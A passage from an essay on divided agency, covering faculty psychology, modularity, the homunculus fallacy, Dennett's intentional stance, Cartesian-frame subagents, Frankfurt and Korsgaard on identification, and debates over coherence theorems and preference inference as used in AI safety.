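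The concession is a problem for anyone who wants to divide the agent, because classes do not compete with each other. A man may have to choose between a swim and a walk on a particular morning, but the class of his swims does not compete with the class of his walks. Likewise, if "appetite" names a class, then appetite cannot want the drink, and "reason" cannot hold the thirsty man back. One of his own desires conflicts with one of his own judgements. So the defenders save the words "reason" and "appetite" from Locke's objection, but only by giving them a meaning that does not fit the roles Plato gave them. Someone who believes that reason and appetite are subagents will have to argue for it on other grounds.

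Maher says that a faculty is more than a group of mental states, because something real in the mind must make those states possible. There is some sense in this. A man with his eyes shut and a stone both see nothing, but the man is able to see and the stone is not, so there must be a difference between them. But this doesn't show that there is a separate difference for every faculty on the list. A man who can walk forwards and backwards doesn't need a separate power for each.

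Maher also acknowledges that his defence assumes the mind is one real, indivisible agent, so he cannot use it as evidence for that unity. Someone who thinks a mind consists of many mechanisms can sort its operations into the same classes without assuming an indivisible soul.

### Does a class explain anything?

Stout illustrates what is wrong with explaining by faculties with a joke from Molière, in which a physician says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A causal explanation relates two things, each of which we can describe without mentioning the other. We can explain why a man fell asleep by saying that he took opium, but we can't explain why opium puts people to sleep by saying that it has a sleep-inducing power, because that restates the same fact in more general words. Stout makes the same objection to attributing a person's unusual persistence to unusual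 strength of will.

The physician's answer has some content, because it locates the cause of sleep in the opium and so rules out the late hour or the patient's faith in his doctor. Once we have grouped opium with other drugs that cause sleep, we can also ask what else they have in common. For example, a patient who has grown used to one of them may need a larger dose of another. The class is informative if the drugs share further properties like this one, and otherwise it is only a list of drugs that cause sleep.

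The same test applies to faculties. "He remembered her name because he has a memory" fails it. Holton's claim that will-power tires in the short run and grows stronger with exercise passes, because a person could keep resolutions even if neither were true. An explanation that names a faculty can therefore be a real one, but only because of what else it claims about the faculty.

### Two ways to sort one refusal

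Classes that we invent for our own purposes can overlap awkwardly. Suppose the thirsty man has drawn a cup of water from a foul well and is about to refuse it. We can sort the six things that happen in his mind by object (what each one is about) or by mode (what kind of operation it is).

| What happens | Object | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| He sees the water in the cup | Water | Knowing |
| He imagines how good it would feel to drink | Water | Knowing |
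| He wants to drink it | Water | Striving |
| He remembers a neighbour who drank from the well and fell ill | Illness | Knowing |
| He judges that the water would make him ill | Illness | Knowing |
| He wants to stay well | Illness | Striving |

Sorting by object gives two groups of three. Each group has its own information and its own desire, so it looks a bit like a small agent, and the conflict is between the two groups. Sorting by mode instead changes nothing about the man, but it gives a group of four and a group of two. Both desires are now in the same group, so the conflict is within striving, and knowing is not part of it.

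Then the man puts down the cup. His decision is a case of striving when classified by mode, but it doesn't clearly belong to either group when classified by object, because the drink would both relieve his thirst and make him ill. Anyone who treats the two object groups as parts of the man will need something outside both to decide between them.

Aquinas and Maher also separate the operations of the senses from those of the intellect. This puts seeing, imagining, remembering the neighbour and wanting the drink in one group, and the judgement and the reasoned wish to stay well in the other. The conflict is again between the groups, much as in Plato, but the memory of the neighbour is now in the same group as the desire for the drink.

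Which division is better depends partly on its purpose. To predict whether the man will drink, it helps to sort by object and compare the strength of the considerations on each side. A doctor who suspects that the man is losing his memory will prefer to sort by mode, because the man may forget his neighbour's illness along with many things unrelated to the well.

Aquinas thought the divisions between faculties were more than a convenience. In his view, only some differences between objects mark different powers. Sight is by nature directed at colour, and it is incidental to sight whether the coloured thing is a man or a stone, so we do not need a separate power for seeing each. By this rule, water and illness are presumably incidental as well. But applying the rule requires some way to find out what a power is directed at by nature. Aquinas's successors mostly relied on introspection, which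 could not settle the disagreement between Hamilton and Maher about feeling. Hamilton gave feeling its own faculty because he found that pleasure and pain were neither knowledge nor desire, but Maher found that they were aspects of knowing and striving, so he did not.

### From a class to a mechanism

The philosopher Jerry Fodor brought faculties back into psychology in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He distinguished *horizontal* faculties, such as memory or judgement, which do the same job whatever the subject matter, from *vertical* ones, which each handle a particular subject, such as language. He credited the vertical kind to Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology. The two kinds correspond roughly to sorting by mode and by object, but Fodor was making claims about mechanisms, which could turn out to be false.

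Fodor calls his proposed mechanisms modules. A module deals with a restricted kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and uses little of what the person knows. Fodor also expected modules to break down in characteristic ways and to develop on their own timetable. These features suggest what a psychologist should look for before treating a class of operations as a mechanism.

One reason to think a division between faculties is real is that they can fail separately. Damage to Broca's area, in the front of the brain, typically leaves people with halting speech but fairly good understanding. Damage to Wernicke's area, further back, typically leaves them with poor understanding and fluent speech that makes little sense. It matters that either ability can fail while the other survives, because if speaking were always the one to fail, it might simply be the harder task for a single damaged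 system. Thirst can also fail by itself. Some people with damage to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, stop feeling thirsty but still understand that they need water, so their doctors tell them to drink on a schedule. This is some evidence that wanting a drink and judging that one needs it depend on different mechanisms.

Breakdowns can mislead us about which parts of a system belong together. When a fuse blows, a car may lose both its radio and its interior light, though they have different functions. Things that fail together may share only a supply, so it helps to have other kinds of evidence.

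Another sign that two faculties are really separate is that they use different information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both, so whatever produces the appearance doesn't use what that person learned by measuring. Fodor calls this informational encapsulation. Socrates's premise that thirst is for drink as such makes a similar claim, that thirst doesn't take into account whether the drink is good. We can test it by telling a thirsty man that the well is foul and seeing whether he still thirsts for its water.

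Psychologists can also check whether abilities improve separately by training one and testing another. If memory were a single power that grew stronger with use, learning one poem should make the next easier to learn. William James tried this on himself. He learned 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo, taking about 50 seconds a line. He then spent 38 days learning the first book of *Paradise Lost* and went back to Hugo for another 158 lines, which took about 57 seconds each. James was only one subject, and he was tired, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if practice strengthened memory as a whole.

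Fodor argued that perception and language are modular, but that forming beliefs and deciding what to do are not, because anything a person knows may be relevant to either. To judge whether the well is foul, the thirsty man might consider the smell of the water, his neighbour's illness, a dry summer or something a doctor once told him. So on Fodor's account, his refusal to drink happens largely outside the modules.

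Modules also do not need aims. The visual process that makes one of two equal lines look longer is not trying to deceive anyone. A person could have separate mechanisms for thirst and judgement that work against each other, as a car's engine and brakes can, without either mechanism wanting anything.

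## When a part counts as an agent, and when the whole does

Subagents need aims, unlike an engine and its brakes. Some philosophers think that no part of a person could want or believe anything, whatever neuroscientists discover, because of what the words "want" and "believe" mean.

### The charge against parts that want

In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny used the term "homunculus fallacy" for describing things in words meant for human beings when those things are not enough like human beings. Its crudest form explains what a man does by putting a little man, or homunculus, inside him. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) cites Descartes, who warned readers of his work on vision not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain looking at the images on the retina. Those eyes would also have to see, so they could not explain seeing. Similarly,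 if the late riser stayed in bed because a part of him considered the morning and decided to stay in bed, we still have to explain why that part decided as it did, and adding a smaller part inside it would only raise the same question again.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker make a broader charge, which does not depend on this regress. They say people are mistaken when they ascribe to a part of an animal something that makes sense only of the whole animal. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, trace the idea to Aristotle's remark about the soul that weaves, and apply it to the brain. They say that a woman, not her brain, thinks and wants things, just as an aeroplane, not its engines, flies. They accept some psychological talk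 about parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, add that the mistake is not strictly a fallacy, because misapplying a word is not an argument, though it leads people into bad arguments.

Bennett and Hacker's reason concerns what would show that something has a belief. A small child who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it shows that she thinks the cat is there. Her prefrontal cortex cannot search for the cat or look puzzled when the cat isn't there. They conclude that nothing would count as the cortex believing that the cat is under the sofa, so the claim that it does is neither true nor false.

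This argument is less about parts than its name suggests. A sales department is part of a company, but it answers letters, cuts its prices when a rival does and complains to the factory about late deliveries. Bennett and Hacker might reply that only the staff do these things. But if "wants" gets its meaning from behaviour, the word fits the department much better than it fits a piece of cortex, although both are parts.

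### Simpler parts with simpler beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers that parts can have simpler versions of the states that whole people have. In a passage that Bennett and Hacker quote, he says that some part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door a few feet ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. The child can say the words and point to his office but has only a vague idea of what a doctor is.

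In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor sets out the conditions that this kind of explanation must meet. The parts must do different and simpler things than the whole does. They must in turn have simpler parts, until the smallest ones do nothing that requires intelligence. The regress ends because each step leaves less to explain. For the late riser, one part might register the warmth of the bed, another the time since he fell asleep, and a third might compare their signals with a threshold. None of them thinks about the morning, and an engineer could build the third from a few switches.

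Bennett and Hacker reply that the child meets some of the ordinary tests for having a belief, while a part of her brain meets none. In their view, a brain "sort of believes" things only in the sense that it is "sort of an ocean" because it has waves. They also ask whether sort of believing something gives a part a reason to act, or only a sort of reason. That question is awkward for anyone who models parts as planning or bargaining.

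Figdor rejects the assumption that parts must do something simpler than the whole. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody thinks it circular to say so. Physicists use equations to determine what counts as rotating at any size, and Figdor thinks psychologists are now getting similar equations. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a mathematical model of learning in which a system anticipates and predicts. They based it on animal data but suggested that it might fit groups of neurons too, and two decades later Suri and Schultz used it to simulate neural activity. If Figdor is right, experiments can settle whether a part anticipates something. But showing that a part anticipates a reward, as one model defines it, would not show that the part can want something like staying in bed.

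### The intentional stance

Dennett also has a test for when something counts as an agent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its material constitution and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what it was built to do. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we need physics to predict what it will do if filled with liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if we can reliably predict much of a thing's behaviour this way, it really does have beliefs and desires.

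The intentional stance has to predict something that we could not have predicted as well without it. Otherwise, everything would seem to count as an agent. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would not move and chose its beliefs to fit. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an earlier statement of his that compares stances by how efficiently they predict behaviour.

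But efficiency depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict the stock market by tracking particles, without ascribing beliefs to anyone. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone notices it. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict every movement of his fingers without seeing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

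Dennett admits that the intentional stance breaks down when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. He says there is then no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. People are tempted to divide the agent in these cases because each part could be consistent even if the whole person is not. On Dennett's test, the division is justified only if treating the person as two rational parts predicts their behaviour better than treating them as one imperfectly rational agent.

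### A thermostat, a craving and a department

Dennett grants that a thermostat, in a minimal sense, believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But someone who knows that it switches the boiler on below 19 degrees can already predict everything it does. Its beliefs are also barely about rooms, since the same device with different attachments could control the level of water in a tank. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. A full list of its switches would then be very long, and it would be much easier to predict what it buys by assuming that it wants to keep the room warm without wasting money.

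A craving has a weaker claim to be an agent than the improved thermostat. Suppose a woman is giving up smoking. Her craving grows with the hours since her last cigarette and jumps when she finishes a meal. We can predict when it will trouble her from these two facts, and adding that the craving believes dinner is over doesn't improve the prediction. One evening she walks to a petrol station for cigarettes because she knows the nearer shop has closed. We can predict the walk from what she wants and knows. To predict it from what the craving wants, we would have to attribute everything she knows to the craving. The craving would have a better claim to be an agent if it had plans of its own. For example, she might keep accepting invitations from friends who smoke, at times when she feels no urge to smoke herself, and lose interest in each friend who gives up.

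The sales department counts as an agent. If its staff earn a bonus for every contract they sign before the end of the quarter, we can predict that it will offer discounts in the last week of March, promise delivery dates that the factory cannot meet and resist a new rule about credit checks. The organisation chart shows only that it sells the company's products. We could also work out what each salesperson wants, but that takes longer, and the predictions about the department would probably still hold if half its staff were replaced. The company as a whole may also count as an agent. Dennett says that the presence of one pattern does not rule out another, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that an organised group can both consist of agents and be capable of agency itself. Theories of coalitional agency apply this idea to single minds.

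Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to its options, choosing between them, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A light switch that responds to movement has almost none of these. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the floor for dust has several, to a low degree. The craving is closer to the light switch, since the woman does the planning and learning.

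### Two kinds of subagent

Even when a part passes Dennett's test, we may want to know how its choices relate to those of the whole. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives an exact answer. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set A of options for an agent, a set E of possible states of its environment, and a rule that assigns an outcome to each pair of option and state. The agent can choose any option in A but does not control which state in E it faces.

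Suppose a company must set a price and decide how many goods to make before it knows how strong demand will be. The outcomes are its profits.

| The company's options | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, large run | 9 | 1 |
| Full price, small run | 6 | 4 |
| Discount, large run | 7 | 5 |
| Discount, small run | 4 | 4 |

If the company promises its retailers that it will never discount, only the first two rows remain, and the columns stay the same. The company after the promise is an *additive subagent* of the company before it, because we can recover the original by adding rows. In the paper's example, a driver rules out a country road but can still choose between the seaside route and the highway.

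A *multiplicative subagent* is one member of a team. Suppose the sales department sets the price and the factory decides how many units to make. For the sales department, the factory's decision is part of the environment.

| The sales department's options | Large run, strong demand | Large run, weak demand | Small run, strong demand | Small run, weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
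| Discount | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The same eight profits appear in both tables. If X is the set of prices, Y the set of production runs and Z the set of states of demand, we have

company: chooses from X × Y, faces Z

sales department: chooses from X, faces Y × Z

where X × Y is the set of all pairs of a price and a run. An online post on the same theory, *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, sums up the difference by saying that additive subagents have fewer options and multiplicative ones have less refined options. By choosing the full price, the sales department narrows the company's choice to two rows of the first table, and the factory picks one of them.

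Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent, as they define it, results from these two steps. For example, if the company could also close for the season, we would get from the company to its sales department by first having the company commit to staying open and then taking one member of the team.

An additive subagent need not be a part in the ordinary sense. If the late riser asks his brother to drag him out of bed at six, he will have fewer options at six than he had at eleven the night before, so the man at six is an additive subagent of the man at eleven. A faculty is more like a multiplicative subagent, because it contributes one component of what the whole does. When a man reaches for a cup, his sight guides the movement and his will starts it. But the theory assumes that an agent freely chooses among its options, and a faculty does not choose anything if it is only a class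 of operations.

Neither kind of subagent needs to have aims. The second table lists profits, but nothing in the definition requires the sales department to care about them. If its staff earn a bonus for every item they sell, they may prefer to offer discounts no matter what the factory does. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using frames to ask how far the members' values match the group's, but they leave probability and most of the work on utility for later. Their frames describe what a part can do, so we still need something like Dennett's test to find out what it wants.

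### Combat and constitution

The company in the first table counts as one agent because we wrote its options as a single list. We can write such a list for any person, even a badly divided one, so the list doesn't show that the person acts as one agent. Dennett's test doesn't quite show it either. It might let us predict that a man will drink from a foul well, but leave open whether he himself acted or was overcome by thirst.

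*Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 1999) contrasts two models of how reason and passion relate. In the *combat model*, which Korsgaard ascribes to Hume, they are independent sources of motivation that compete for control. If a man is thirsty but judges that he shouldn't drink, he acts on whichever motive is stronger. In the *constitutional model*, which she finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different jobs. Thirst inclines the man to drink, and he uses reason to decide whether to do so.

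Korsgaard compares a person to a state. If a parliament votes for a tax, the whole country has imposed it, including the members who voted against it. If a general seizes the treasury, he has taken the money and the country has not, even if he takes exactly what the tax would have raised. Korsgaard argues that an action is likewise a person's own when it comes from his constitution, and so from him as a whole. Otherwise, on her view, some force in him or on him produced it, and it is more like an event than an action.

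She also derives a norm from this, that a good action is one the person chooses in a way that unifies him. She reads Plato's justice and Kant's categorical imperative as principles for choosing this way. The combat model cannot accommodate such a norm, because it describes only which side won and treats the person as merely the place where they fought.

### The unwilling addict

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives a different account of what makes a desire a person's own in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have *first-order desires* to do things, such as take a drug, and *second-order desires* about which desires to have. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. When someone does want a particular desire to move him to act, Frankfurt calls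 this a *second-order volition*. A person identifies with one of his desires by having a second-order volition about it.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He has a second-order volition, because he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on, but the craving is too strong and he takes the drug. Frankfurt says the addict has identified with the desire to refrain, so he can truthfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has the same two first-order desires but does not care which wins. A third, the willing addict, is glad to be moved by his craving.

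All three addicts take the drug, and their cravings may be equally strong, so the combat model describes them in the same way. It may predict their behaviour well enough, but it cannot explain why only the unwilling addict has been defeated.

On Korsgaard's model, the unwilling addict's reason rejected the drug and the craving overrode it, so taking the drug did not come from him as a whole. This explains why he feels that something happened to him. But he also called his dealer, counted his money and thought of an excuse to leave work. He did all this intelligently, and we would have used his beliefs to predict it. If taking the drug was only something that happened to him, it is strange that so much of his mind helped bring it about. Korsgaard could say that an action can come from a person's constitution to a greater or lesser degree, and that this one did so only in its choice of means.

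Frankfurt's account handles the phone call more easily. The man acts intentionally, but on a desire he does not want to act on. This also requires no subagents, because the craving has an object but no plans, and the volition is an attitude the man takes towards the craving. Frankfurt's hierarchy therefore has several layers but only one agent.

### Is the judge one more part?

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is just another desire. Adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why the man should side with it, and a third-order desire about the second-order one would raise the same question. Suppose someone who grew up in a family that despised dancing loves to dance, but wants this love never to move him. Frankfurt's account implies that he has identified with not dancing, when his family's disapproval may be what is foreign to him.

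Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to a desire. Later he added that the person must be satisfied with the arrangement, meaning that he has no active interest in changing it. This satisfaction is only the absence of an interest, so it does not add another part. But an addict who has given up from exhaustion may also have no interest in changing anything, and it would be odd to conclude that the craving has become his own.

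Korsgaard faces a similar objection. If reason decides which suggestions to act on, then reason looks like one more part, and if it prevails because it is stronger, then combat between the parts still determines what the agent does. She can answer that a procedure is a relation between parts and does not compete with them, just as majority rule is not one of the voters. Reason's authority to decide also does not depend on its strength. Football players could easily overpower the referee, but his decisions still count, and if they did overpower him they would no longer be playing football.

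That still leaves the question of who follows the procedure. Korsgaard had argued earlier that someone who deliberates must think of herself as something over and above her desires, whether or not such a thing exists. *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019), an essay in a student journal, calls this view basically incoherent. It argues that our ethical principles may be valid only if there really is an enduring self, in which case acting as if there were one is not enough.

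Dennett's way of stopping the regress could work here too. Simple mechanisms that do not themselves deliberate could do the deciding, with no judge inside the man. This would explain how he decides, but not why the decision has more authority than the craving, since a craving also depends on simple mechanisms. The arbitrator in a composite model may therefore be either the rule that actually selects the addict's action or the rule that has the right to select it. Korsgaard is looking for the second, while a forecaster needs the first, which in the addict's case favours the craving.

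## What a single utility function says about an agent

If a single ranking fits everything the addict does, a forecaster can predict what he will do tonight without including the arbitrator. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which such a ranking exists. It is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences with certain features match some mathematical object, in this case a utility function. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on how AI safety researchers use such results, writes that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms "can be represented as maximizing expected utility". In other words, the agent behaves *as if* it maximised a utility function, whether or not anything inside it calculates one.

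A soap film on a flat wire ring settles into a flat disc, the smallest surface that spans the ring. We can predict this by giving shapes with smaller areas higher scores and assuming that the film maximises its score. But each molecule in the film only pulls on its neighbours, and none of them measures the area.

A unitary model can therefore be true of a system built from many parts. This can happen when one part always gets its way, as with the three friends on their Sundays, or when the parts keep to an agreement. Suppose the late riser really does contain an evening part and a morning part, and they have agreed that he gets up at six from Monday to Saturday and stays in bed on Sunday. If neither part ever breaks the agreement, one ranking predicts all his mornings. It puts the run above sleep from Monday to Saturday and below it on Sunday.

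An agent that calculates scores won't necessarily make choices that fit a single ranking. A chess program, for example, may score every position it considers but search some lines of play more deeply than others, and so make choices that no single ranking of positions would produce.

The theorem also doesn't explain why anyone prefers anything. If we assign the run a utility of 3 because the man prefers it, then using that number to explain his preference would be circular.

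### Three cottages and a fee

The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, so we need a reason to think an agent will or should satisfy them. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump.

Suppose a woman is booking a holiday cottage. The lighthouse has the best view but is an hour from the station. The mill has a slightly worse view and is forty minutes away. The farm has the worst view and is twenty minutes away. She hardly notices an extra twenty minutes, so when two cottages differ by only that much, she chooses the one with the better view. But forty extra minutes is too much for her. So she prefers the lighthouse to the mill, the mill to the farm, and the farm to the lighthouse.

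Suppose also that she would pay £5 to swap any of these cottages for the one she prefers to it. After she books the farm, a dealer in bookings approaches her.

1. The dealer offers her the mill in exchange for the farm and £5. She prefers the mill, so she accepts.
2. He offers her the lighthouse in exchange for the mill and £5. She prefers the lighthouse, so she accepts.
3. He offers her the farm in exchange for the lighthouse and £5. She prefers the farm, so she accepts.

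She now has the cottage she started with and £15 less. If her preferences stay the same, the dealer can begin again.

This version of the pump works only if she considers each offer separately. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can work backwards. She would accept the last one, so taking the lighthouse would leave her at the farm, having paid £15. She would rather stay at the mill, having paid £5, so she refuses the second offer.

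But a cleverer dealer can still get money out of her. He tells her that she can have the lighthouse now for £5, or wait. If she waits, she can have the mill for free or wait again. If she waits again, she can choose between the farm and the lighthouse, both free. She works backwards as before. At the last choice she would take the farm. At the middle choice, waiting would therefore get her the farm, so she would take the mill. Waiting now would therefore get her the mill, so she pays £5 for the lighthouse. She could have had it for free by waiting twice, and she knew about every offer from the start.

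Thornley mentions a 2022 book in which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. Gustafsson notes that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises it, any history of behaviour is consistent with having a utility function, because the agent could have one that rates exactly that history above all others. It is easy to write one down. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. Then

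U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the agent does, it gets the highest possible score.

Even the woman with the cottages maximises this function. She gets a point each time she accepts a swap, so she scores three points by making all three swaps and fewer by stopping early. Her preferences over histories are not cyclic either, because having the farm after three swaps and having it before any swaps are different histories, and she can rank one above the other. The money pump argument applies to her only if we treat the two as the same outcome.

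Shah gives the example of a robot that twitches because its motors follow a random number generator. It maximises the utility function above as well as anything else does, but nobody would say that it is trying to achieve anything. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

We can restore some content by restricting what the utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a system in which the current state and action fully determine the next state, and assigns values only to the state at some final time. Suppose that only the cottage the woman occupies in August matters, and that the dealer makes her a single offer, of the cottage she prefers to the one she has booked. Depending on which she has booked, she swaps the farm for the mill, the mill for the lighthouse or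 the lighthouse for the farm. No ranking that puts one cottage above another fits all three choices. A three-way tie does fit them, so we also need some reason to think that she isn't indifferent. Her willingness to pay for each swap would be such a reason, if the final state includes the money she has left.

Restricting preferences to final states leaves out the histories that people also care about. A marathon runner wants to reach the finishing line on foot and would not be satisfied with a taxi, though she would end up in the same place. Whether an agent's preferences concern only final states depends on the agent and doesn't follow from the theorem.

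Another reply, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between utility and goals. A utility function for the twitching robot has to include every twitch, so it is longer than a description of the mechanism and predicts no better. Dennett makes the same objection to ascribing beliefs to a lectern. A utility function is informative about an agent when it is much shorter than a list of the agent's actions, and Shah's function is such a list.

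Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacks. She argues that coherence arguments give a reason to expect a push towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. For example, once the woman notices that she has paid £15 for the cottage she already had, she may decide that forty minutes on the road isn't so bad. That would remove the cycle and leave her with an ordinary ranking.

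She could also refuse to change and say she got what she paid for, since each swap gave her something she valued at £5 or more. I think a person can hold this position without contradiction. A shop owner would find it harder to hold, because a shop that trades in circles runs out of cash however much its owner enjoys the trades. The pressure to change is therefore stronger where something outside the agent, such as bankruptcy or natural selection, penalises the loss.

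### What the theorems assume

Thornley went through the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety cite and found no proof of their frequent claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. For example, paying £5 for a lighthouse is dominated if the agent could have it for free. These writers add that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that such systems will behave like expected utility maximisers.

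The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms about preference and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The closest result is the complete class theorem, which states that a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible state of the world a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so using it to show that a sensible agent must have a single ranking means assuming most of the conclusion.

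Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem of his own. Let A(x, y) be the amount the agent would pay to move from x to y. A negative amount means that someone would have to pay the agent to move. For the woman with the cottages,

A(farm, mill) = A(mill, lighthouse) = A(lighthouse, farm) = 5

A money pump is a circle of moves for which the agent would pay more than zero in total, and here the total is £15. Shah proves that if there are no such circles, and the agent would pay to move from x to y and from y to z, then it would have to be paid to move from z back to x. If the woman would pay £5 for each of the first two moves and there were no money pump, the dealer would have to pay her at least £10 to go from the lighthouse back to the farm, as we would expect if she prefers the lighthouse.

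Thornley accepts the proof but replies that it rules out only cycles, which is not enough for a utility function. Someone might prefer the lighthouse to the mill and the mill to the farm, but have no preference between the lighthouse and the farm. Her preferences contain no cycle, but they are not transitive in the sense the theorems require, because she doesn't find the lighthouse at least as good as the farm. Shah himself points out that his theorem also assumes that there is an amount for every pair and that it stays the same over time. Assuming an amount for every pair already assumes completeness.

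By the end of the exchange, Shah and Thornley agree about the mathematics. Shah grants that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he finds that sense odd because any plain-English version of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions. That is fair in general, but completeness is a bad condition to leave out, because an agent with preferential gaps fails it, and whether such an agent can be exploited is a separate question. Shah and Thornley also agree that no theorem of this kind shows that an AI system will have goals, although Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for that on other grounds.

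### Planning and wanting

Even when a utility function fits an agent and is short enough to be informative, the unitary model still separates the agent's beliefs and method of choosing from its utilities. This division looks rather like the one between reason and desire, but the two sides have different jobs, so they don't compete as Plato's parts do. An observer may still not be able to tell them apart. When the late riser sleeps until nine, he may want to sleep and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to run and be bad at getting what he wants.

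Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem formally. They have in mind a computer program that watches people and tries to learn what they want so that it can help them. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a *policy* π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

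p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward function R.

The thirsty man from the earlier example can either drink or refuse. He drinks from a clean well and refuses to drink from a foul one. All four of the following descriptions fit this policy.

| How he chooses | Reward for drinking clean water | Reward for refusing clean water | Reward for drinking foul water | Reward for refusing foul water |
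|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drinks clean water and refuses foul water whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes a sensible man who wants to drink but doesn't want to be ill. The second describes a man who wants to be poisoned and gets every choice wrong. In the third row, he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does, which is Shah's construction again. In the last row, he wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.

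Swapping the sensible man for his opposite works for any policy. If p is a planner, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A planner that maximises R and a planner that minimises −R behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for every reward function and every policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. So a person's behaviour is compatible with any set of wants unless we assume something about how they choose.

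Watching him for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation. The choice of description matters a great deal to anyone who tries to help him, since a helper who believes he wants to be poisoned will bring him foul water. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the difference between the best total reward someone could have obtained and the total they got. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function that fits the man's behaviour and under which the helper's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

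### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

The hypothesis that a man wants poison but always fails to get it seems absurdly complicated, which is a natural objection to it. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of a thing.

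By this measure, the sensible man and his opposite are almost equally simple. Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the rewards, turns a program for one into a program for the other. This lengthens the program by the same small amount no matter how complicated the man is.

Some of the other descriptions are even simpler, and are among the simplest available. Applying the planner to the rewards must produce the man's policy, so no pair that fits him can be much shorter than the policy itself. The description of him as a man of fixed habit is barely longer than the policy, since it consists of the policy and the statement that he wants nothing. The same is true of the description in which he gets a reward for whatever he does.

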